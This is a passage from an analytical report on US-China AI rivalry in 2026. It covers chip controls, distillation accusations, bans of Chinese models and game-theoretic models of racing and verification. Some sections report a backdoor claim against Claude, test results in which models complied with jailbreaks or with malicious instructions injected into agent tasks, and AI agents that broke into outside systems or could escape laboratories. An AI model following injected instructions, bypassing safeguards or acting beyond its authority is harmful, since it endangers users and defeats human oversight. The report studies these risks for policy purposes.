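The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

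### Kimi K3 and the evidence of distillation

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July. It was one of the largest models from any Chinese developer, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), and it did well at coding and reasoning. Silicon Valley was shocked by how close it came to the best American models, according to Xiao. Within a week, American officials were arguing that Moonshot had not achieved this on its own.

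They accused it of distillation, that is, training its model on an American model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. An outsider can rarely prove distillation from the finished model, so the best evidence is usually in the account records of the company that sold access to the original.

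Anthropic had published some evidence of this kind in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. It traced the accounts partly through IP addresses and details of the requests. These claims are specific, and a company has little innocent reason to open thousands of fraudulent accounts. But only Anthropic can examine the full records, and it competes with all three companies. The exchanges also took place months before Kimi K3 came out.

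On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made an accusation about a newer model. He said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to train Kimi K3.

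Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation by writing that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic had in fact launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before Kimi K3 came out. That is still far too short to build such a large model from nothing, but developers train models in stages, and a company could use another model's answers in the last few weeks to improve a nearly finished one. The timing therefore makes it unlikely that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5, but it does not rule out some distillation near the end of training.

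Several AI experts quoted by Shen objected to the word "stealing" because copyright does not protect a model's output. That is a good objection to calling distillation theft of intellectual property, but it does not excuse using false accounts, which would break the seller's terms regardless of copyright law.

### Sanctions threatened and imposed

Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese model makers the day before Kratsios spoke, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce answered on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and were "typical acts of AI hegemony", Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. In its full Chinese statement, the ministry also said that nearly 200 American start-ups had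 urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

The ministry again made legal and technical arguments on 9 September, the day after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called distillation a neutral method that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action.

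The accusation of double standards is partly right. An American company that trains on a Chinese model's answers uses the same technique, but the permission is different. The Chinese developers in question publish their weights for others to use and adapt, while Anthropic sells access under conditions and refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions in a separate case, on five Chinese companies and investment entities linked to Linwei Ding. An American jury had convicted Ding earlier in the year of stealing confidential technology from Google. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), he founded a company in Shanghai and promoted it as able to reproduce Google's AI infrastructure, and a Beijing venture capital firm gave it seed money. Prosecutors had to prove the theft in court, so the evidence is much stronger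 than anything Kratsios offered about Kimi K3. Beijing still referred to the "so-called" theft of trade secrets and condemned the sanctions together with a new ban on Chinese models.

### American tests and bans of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the government, published the best-known American tests of Chinese AI, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks.

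These results should be useful to Chinese officials who worry about criminals misusing AI, since the same weaknesses would put Chinese users at risk. But CAISI also measured how often the models repeated what it called inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and compared their cost and performance with those of American products. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Publishing the safety test with a political test and a product comparison made it easy for Beijing to dismiss all three. The results are also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models.

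The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in late July 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products, but made the order public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order covers 102 agencies and includes other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the reason was a risk that sensitive federal data would reach China, while Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) said the department had not specified the threat.

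The risk of data transfer is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to the company's servers. It is a weaker reason to ban an American application that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on American computers, since the model does not send anything to China by itself. To justify banning such an application, officials would have to be worried about hidden faults in the model or the kind of poor resistance to attack that CAISI found. The immediate effect was probably small, because ChinaTechNews found no public sign that agencies had been using DeepSeek in their working systems.

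The Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that China put equal emphasis on development and security and kept its AI "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry was defending a company's market with almost the same three words Xi had used about AI risk with the Politburo in 2025. It also asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue, which American negotiators want to keep separate from such disputes.

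Meanwhile, American companies had been adopting Chinese models quickly. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report on this that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and acknowledged that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

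The chairs' last recommendation would reduce dependence on China but not the general dangers of open models, because criminals can misuse an American open model just as easily. The report is not binding, and the chairs will lose their posts in January because the Democrats won the House in November. The companies the chairs criticised also gave Beijing some of its best evidence that American business does not share Washington's alarm.

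### A backdoor claim and other Chinese measures

In the summer of 2026 China's national vulnerability database, a state-run register of software flaws, reported what it called a backdoor in Claude. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's protections. The term usually implies that someone put it there on purpose, whereas an ordinary vulnerability may be a mistake. After the report, Alibaba told its staff to stop using the model.

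Xiao presents the episode as a sign that mistrust had spread into AI security but gives no technical details of the flaw. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether it was a backdoor, a mistake, or a normal function that looked suspicious, such as reporting usage to the software's maker. As with Kratsios's charge against Moonshot, a state body made a serious claim about a rival's leading company, and those who had to act on it could not check it from the public evidence.

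Alibaba's ban probably cost Anthropic little, since Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. It may have mattered more inside China. Chen Yixin, the security minister, later warned that Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products, and a ban at one of the country's largest technology companies signaled to other employers what the authorities might expect of them. The ban also helped Alibaba, which sells its own Qwen models.

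China has also restricted American chips, even while complaining that it could not buy enough of them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, just as BIS relaxed its policy on the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to block the chip. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. Chinese laboratories wanted the chips immediately, but officials also wanted to protect Huawei's market and avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

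Chinese authorities have also tried to keep knowledge and talent at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that the visitors might reveal confidential information or be detained by US authorities. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents.

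Travel limits matter especially for safety work. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they should not have to fear that joining a technical discussion will cause trouble with future travel. She proposes meeting online or in third countries. She blames no one for the problem, but her own government is partly responsible.

### Two organisations

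Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, when he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries, that December, and China launched WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026. Some people in Washington saw WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, according to Xiao, but Li had proposed it five months before Pax Silica was launched.

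| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | China | United States |
| Purpose | Cooperation on AI development and governance, with wider access for developing countries | Secure supply chains among partners, from critical minerals to chips and data centres |
| Members | Include Pakistan, a founding member | Include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia; Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined later |

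The two organisations do different jobs, and a country could in principle belong to both, but they compete for influence. Washington can offer chips and investment to countries that keep sensitive technology away from China, and Beijing can offer open models and a say in the rules. Neither organisation was set up to test frontier models or contain their failures.

Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee Washington's trust either. Singapore was a founding member, yet BIS put it on the November list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

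### How far behind China is

The two countries are much further apart in computing power than in the quality of their models. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

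This comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't show how the two countries compare overall. A laboratory can spread its work over several data centres. Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad, which is why the November rule matters so much to both governments.

American models lead Chinese ones by a matter of months, perhaps six to twelve by Amodei's spring estimate. In November, American models held the top three places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. But the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among downloadable models on Artificial Analysis's index.

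Chinese laboratories may stay so close with so much less computing power because they use it more efficiently, rent or smuggle American chips, or learn from American models through distillation. All of these explanations are probably true to some degree. To the extent that efficiency is the reason, chip controls would delay the laboratories only a little, but to the extent that they rely on American chips or models, stricter enforcement could widen the American lead. Each government has stressed the explanations that support its policy, with American officials pointing to smuggling and distillation and Chinese officials to research and innovation.

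The two gaps also produce different fears. American officials fear that their lead in models could disappear within a year, while a Chinese official looking at Horinger sees a chip shortage that could become permanent if AI starts to improve itself and the country with more chips pulls away. Huawei's progress offers Beijing some relief. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026). But handling traffic means running a model, which is usually easier to move to new chips than training one.

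### Safety or advantage

One way to separate the motives is to ask whether a government would still want a measure if its country were far ahead in AI. It would still want to keep its secrets off a foreign company's servers, but it would have much less reason to stop a rival that was far behind from renting 800 chips.

| Motive | Measures | Reason for placing them here |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly security | American removal of DeepSeek's app from federal agencies; limits on Chinese robots and power inverters | They protect particular data and systems, whoever leads in AI |
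| Mainly advantage | American chip controls; trade-secret sanctions; Pax Silica; Chinese preference for domestic chips | They protect a lead, an industry or a supply chain |
| Both, inseparably | Action against distillation; the House chairs' proposals; the backdoor claim and Alibaba's ban | A real danger and a commercial gain point to the same measure |

Chip controls are the most disputed of these measures. Amodei would class them as safety measures, but no chip rule requires an American laboratory to use its lead for safety work. In 2026 the administration also loosened restrictions on selling one powerful chip while tightening restrictions on renting others. This is easier to explain as an effort to manage trade and competitive advantage than as a response to the technology's dangers.

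Of these measures, distillation is the one that most plausibly endangers both countries. A developer that copies a model's hacking ability may not copy its safeguards, and if it then publishes the weights, criminals anywhere can use the copied model. Both governments say they fear that outcome, but American officials mostly talked about property. Kratsios spoke of stealing, and Jacob Helberg of the State Department called distillation a "heist". Beijing would have found it harder to treat the matter as commercial rivalry if American officials had published tests of what a distilled model would help a criminal do.

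Even the measures in the first row protect one country from the other. None of the measures in the table would help either government stop an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory.

### The measures beside the summits

| Date | Meetings | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | | BIS starts to consider H200 sales to China case by case |
| 14 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | |
| 31 May | | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need chip licences |
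| July | | China launches WAICO; Moonshot releases Kimi K3; Bessent threatens sanctions; Homeland Security orders the removal of DeepSeek without announcing it |
| 8 September | | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation |
| 20 and 24 September | Negotiators meet in New York; Trump and Xi meet at the White House | |
| 19 October | | Washington publishes the DeepSeek order and imposes the trade-secret sanctions |
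| 16 November | | BIS issues its rule on rented chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The rule takes effect |
| 20 November | | House committee chairs publish their report on Chinese models |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami | |

In early September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington came close to following this advice that month. It made accusations before Xi's visit, but it did not impose the trade-secret sanctions or publish the July order against DeepSeek until almost four weeks after the visit. Officials may have waited on purpose, or the paperwork may have taken that long. They went against the advice in November, when the chip rule took effect on the day the two presidents met.

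The meetings continued despite these actions. China's replies became firmer, from urging Washington to correct itself in June to threatening countermeasures in September and November, but its statements in July, September and October also asked for dialogue. Ng reported that the leaders had extended the trade truce until 10 January 2027, about five weeks before foreign data centres will need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers. Negotiators who want to renew the truce will therefore have to take the chip rule into account, whether or not it is on the agenda.

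## Why shared fear does not remove mistrust

The US government says its chip rules keep Americans safe, and the Chinese government says the same rules threaten China. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why both can be sincere. No authority can make states keep their promises, so each has to protect itself, and many of the ways it does so leave others less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also blockade any country with a coast.

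Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, whereas Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out at great expense, which was still much better than letting Russia build alone. He therefore favoured building, and never considered that neither country might build.

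The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when attacking is easier than defending. Frontier AI meets the first condition. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software, while China's security minister named the same model as a danger to critical infrastructure. It is less certain that AI makes attacking easier than defending. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes analysts who expect AI to help attackers, for example by finding an enemy's hidden submarines, and others who think countermeasures would defeat such attempts. While this remains unsettled, a cautious government will plan for attackers to have the advantage.

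### A game with two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain their most advanced AI projects or race ahead. If both show restraint, each gets 3 points, the best result for either. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are illustrative, but they follow the order of preferences in the "Stag Hunt", the story Jervis uses, in which hunters can catch a stag together but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit.

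Each state does better to restrain if the other does, since 3 is better than 2. But neither can be sure what the other will do. Let *p* be the chance that the other restrains. A state that restrains gets 3*p* on average, and a state that races gets 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than 1/2. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each thinks the other has only a 40 per cent chance of restraining.

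If both governments come to fear that a race could end in disaster, the value of a mutual race might fall from 1 to 0.5. Restraint is then the better choice if *p* is more than 1/3, so the same two governments would restrain. But if they also decide that being left behind would be worse than they had thought, −1 instead of 0, *p* must be more than 3/5, and they need more trust than they did before they had either fear.

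| What both governments believe | Both restrain | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Chance of the other's restraint must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A race could end in disaster | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| A race could end in disaster, and being left behind is worse | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 3/5 |

Whether the two countries race depends on how much worse each thinks it would be to be left behind than to race together. Fear of disaster makes racing together look worse, but fear of the rival also makes being left behind look worse. The two fears tend to grow together, because a government that expects AI to become powerful enough to escape human control will usually also expect it to give great power to whoever does control it. Amodei expressed both fears in his September essay and concluded that American companies should slow down only as far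 as their lead allows.

These figures assume that disaster can happen only if both states race, but a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI and harm both. If that danger also takes 0.5 from each state when only one races, the required chance is 2/5 for governments that fear only a disaster and 4/7 for those that also fear being left behind. The numbers change, but alarm can still raise or lower the required trust.

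Alarm also affects *p*. Beijing has reason to expect restraint from American officials if it believes they mainly fear losing control of AI, but it should expect them to race if it believes they mainly fear China. New chip restrictions three days before a summit make the second belief more plausible.

### Would either state rather win?

Everything so far assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian doubts this in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). He argues that military AI is worse than a simple security dilemma because both countries hope to use it to change the balance in their own favour, not merely to preserve their positions. The Trump administration's stated goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged"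 dominance supports his claim about the United States.

If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and trust makes no difference. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest this way, with each country's security equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses always loses. This conclusion is hard to avoid because the formula leaves out disasters that harm both countries. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. The incidents of summer 2026 weaken this argument, since AI agents have already broken into real systems.

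Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If so, a rival might go to war to stop the other side from building it. Katzke and Futerman therefore see a problem of trust, like the Stag Hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating but each needs to trust that the other will. Their argument is strongest if leaders expect superintelligence. A government that expects only somewhat better weapons and a richer economy may still prefer to try to win the race.

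Fear has a different effect on governments that would rather win. If a race between them becomes the worst outcome of all, Jervis explains, the game turns into "Chicken", in which each player tries to convince the other that it will not give way. If one state seems terrified of disaster, its rival may keep racing and expect it to hold back. Governments in this position have a reason to hide their alarm, or to suspect that the other side's alarm is a trick to make them stop first.

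In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much fear would be enough to make two states pause work on superintelligence instead of racing. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. They measure the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

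For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas give two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning, before a state will pause. With moderate uncertainty about the technology, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if the catastrophe is at least about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause while its rival races only if the ratio is at least about 2.2. Between these thresholds, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If there is less uncertainty, so that cutting corners brings a more reliable advantage, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. Two governments could therefore regard the loss of control as several times worse than victory is good and still race.

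When the states are unequal, another outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leading state is frightened enough to pause, but the state behind takes the opportunity to race. American officials who oppose a slowdown expect China to do this.

Roussel and colleagues think the fear is growing, so a pause may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is expert warnings, opinion polls, and government actions from 2023 onward. Much of the evidence from the US government dates from the Biden administration, and Trump has since rescinded the executive order they cite. They also assume that both sides know how bad a catastrophe would be. Officials in Washington and Beijing have to estimate this and guess each other's estimate.

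### Racing to the precipice

Governments that mistrust each other usually want to know how much progress the other side has made. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival, so at the maximum enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

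Suppose two teams each know exactly how capable the other is. The weaker team could overtake the leader by dropping its precautions, so the leader has to drop some of its own until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. The leader's safety level ends up equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so the danger is greatest when the lead is narrow and enmity is high. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were half as great, the safety level would double to 0.6.

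The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum enmity; capability matters a good deal | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half as much enmity; capability matters half as much | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger is lowest in both rows when teams do not know where they stand, because they then gain less from taking a risk. Sharing what each team knows privately increases the danger in the first row and reduces it in the second. With five teams instead of two, the first figure in the first row rises from zero to 60 per cent, so a race among several companies in each country could be more dangerous than one between two governments.

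The United States and China resemble the teams with public information more than the ignorant ones. Anyone can look up how their models compare, and the American lead is usually put at months. But Armstrong and colleagues made several assumptions that do not fit 2026 well:

- One winner builds one decisive AI. Laboratories actually release one model after another, and rivals catch up.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, models that nobody had released broke into outside systems, so a laboratory in second place could cause one too.
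- At maximum enmity, a rival's success is exactly as bad as a disaster. Many people would think human extinction far worse than any rival's victory.
- The teams cannot make agreements or inspect each other's precautions.

The last assumption limits what the result means for diplomacy. Armstrong and colleagues studied knowledge of *capability*, so they did not show that it would be dangerous for Washington to know how well Chinese laboratories contain their agents. Knowing this might reassure Washington.

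A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), also qualifies the finding about information. It found that learning about a rival can reduce competition as well as increase it, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Knowing too little is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they are stronger and go to war expecting to win. Governments may need more information to avoid this mistake than the amount that best discourages laboratories from cutting corners.

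### Whose AI will cause the disaster?

Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing agree that there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system, but each side expects the other country's laboratories to be the ones that lose control. Each will then want the other to stop, and will see its own restraint as leaving the technology to the less careful developer. In the game, this belief lowers each country's payoff from being left behind.

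Amodei reasons this way when he contrasts careful American companies with projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese official could make the same argument against American companies, citing OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

The two sides also raise different problems. In the unofficial talks that Geopolitechs describes, Chinese participants mostly discussed chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Americans wanted to discuss systems that deceive people or act beyond their instructions, and said governments had to prepare before a catastrophe happened. Some Chinese participants answered that a country so worried about frontier AI should regulate its own companies first. This is a reasonable demand, and no federal law yet meets it. The Americans replied that state laws and existing consumer protection rules already cover AI, which is true but does not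 address most of the risks they had raised.

### Safety research that helps a rival

Governments could share safety research without agreeing on who is to blame, but some of that research would also make the recipient's AI more capable. Researchers who test whether a model can design a new pathogen have to work out what designing one involves. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents, but it also produces a better product or weapon. The US government asked for controllable AI in its June 2026 memorandum partly so that the armed forces could use more of it.

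Sheehan proposes deciding what to share by comparing how much a technique improves a model's safety with how much it adds to the model's capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. The principle is sensible, but nobody knows how to measure "25 per cent safer". An American laboratory's own staff might disagree about whether a technique meets the test, and an intelligence agency will tend to emphasise the gain in capability. Where direct technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests that officials instead discuss their general approach to testing, though they would learn less from each other as well as reveal less.

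### Promises that nobody can check

Trust matters less when each side can see what the other is doing. Jervis notes that inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later ones. If a state holds back and discovers early that its rival is racing, it can start again before it falls far behind. This limits both the harm to that state and the rival's gain from cheating.

AI is hard to inspect because the important evidence is software, data and ideas. Most proposals therefore concentrate on chips, which are physical objects made by few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies. He suggests starting with domestic rules, such as requiring notice to the government before a large training run. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic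 Energy Agency, would later check each country's rules and test ways of inspecting data centres. Only countries that took part could buy advanced chips.

Belfield describes a way to check for undeclared training runs without showing the auditor what any chip is working on. The auditor would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

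Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further and drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the threshold some governments have begun to use to define the most powerful models, and about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

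The coalition would have to check four things:

| What to check | How | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Sales records, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers | Owners may have hidden or smuggled some already |
| New chips | Tracking from the factory | China is building its own supply chain |
| Use of the chips | Inspectors on site, and later tamper-resistant devices in the chips | Inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets |
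| Research on better algorithms | Legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers | A few people can develop an idea with little equipment |

Advances in research are the biggest weakness of verification by counting chips. Belfield says his own plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large data centres. Chinese laboratories have kept within months of American ones with far less computing power, so efficiency gains may already be making chip counts less useful. Beijing would also have less reason to accept inspections in return for chips as Huawei's chips improve.

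Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their draft treaty: lost benefits from AI, losses for industry, leaks of sensitive information, some risk of helping authoritarian rule, and the end of the American lead. They accept that the political will for it does not exist. Even readers who doubt their estimate of the danger can learn from the draft how much intrusion a reliable ban would require.

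Chinese experts fear that even joint testing of models could become a cover for spying. According to Geopolitechs, they also doubt that American promises will last, because Congress or the next president could abandon an agreement or use what China had disclosed under it as evidence of bad behaviour. Inspections cannot solve this problem. Jervis argues that it applies to states in general, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

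### Accidents that look like cheating

Even a well-monitored agreement could break down if one side mistook an accident for a violation. Suppose that in one year out of ten an AI system from one country accidentally does serious damage in the other, and that officials mistake half of these accidents for attacks. The chance of a false alarm would then be 5 per cent each year and about 40 per cent over ten years. If either government would abandon restraint after a single apparent attack, the agreement would be unlikely to last for decades, even if neither side ever cheated.

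The incident channel exists to make such mistakes rarer. A government can also protect itself by waiting for better evidence, and Jervis argues that states with a margin of safety can risk waiting. AI may reduce that margin. Qi warns that fast automated systems could turn an isolated incident into a military confrontation before commanders can contain it. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already penetrated its systems.

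### How each side reads the other's warnings

Some Chinese experts suspect that American talk of AI safety is meant to lock in an American lead, and that Washington offers guardrails when that lead is small. Amodei's plan is consistent with this suspicion, since it would slow American companies only while export controls hold China back. So is Washington's practice of offering safety talks but refusing to discuss chips in them.

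The record does not fit the supposed pattern very well. American officials held the Geneva talks in May 2024, when their lead was larger. Chinese and American models began trading places at the top of some rankings in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited by Geopolitechs, but the Trump administration showed little interest in talks for most of that year. Washington has not asked China to slow down, and Trump opposes slowing down, so his administration can hardly be using a slowdown to preserve the current ranking. Scientists such as Bengio have asked for limits that would also bind American laboratories, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give up the American lead. The Chinese suspicion is therefore well founded for chip controls and Amodei's conditions, but it is a poor explanation of American safety concerns in general.

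American sceptics, in turn, doubt China's good faith. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in October 2025 that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. The institute cited Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. Other sceptics suspect that Beijing uses safety to slow American laboratories, obtain chips, or write the world's rules for AI.

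When the leaders of American laboratories called in September for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering. If Beijing mainly wanted to slow those laboratories, it should have welcomed the calls. China has also restricted an AI agent in its own state firms, which did nothing to slow American companies. The suspicion that Chinese officials want to trade safety promises for looser controls on chip exports is more plausible. Sheehan, who supports dialogue, says Washington should walk away if that is all they want, because a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will not carry them out properly.

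The suspicion about global rules is correct, but wanting to write the rules is not evidence of bad faith, because a country can also fear what would happen without them. China openly says that the United Nations should lead, and it has launched its own AI organisation. The United States wants influence over the rules too. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes an American strategy of setting the world's standards in practice by having the best technology.

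American officials may also overestimate how hard China is racing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". According to Lu, China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and its policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Alibaba's plans suggest otherwise, and China may look restrained only because it lacks the chips to go faster. Still, if Rendall and colleagues are right, Washington is underestimating *p* and may help start the race it fears.

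Jervis describes how such misreadings become fixed. A government that knows its own measures are defensive assumes that its rival knows this too, so it takes any objection as a sign of hostile plans. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that a country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience. A government can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that its rival acts only out of fear. British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

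### Cooperation without trust

Many people who accept all of this still think the two countries can reduce the danger. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake. Officials would meet to become confident that the other side understands a risk, but they would not have to trust its intentions. Americans cannot rely on a Chinese official's statement that his government takes a risk seriously, but after several hours of detailed questions they can usually tell whether anyone has thought about it. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, each side will assume that the other is neglecting safety altogether.

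Sheehan expects the two countries to learn from each other. American researchers have more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, while Chinese regulators have run a system of compulsory registration and testing for years without greatly slowing their industry. He does not want the United States to copy China's controls on speech, but he thinks it could learn from how that system is run.

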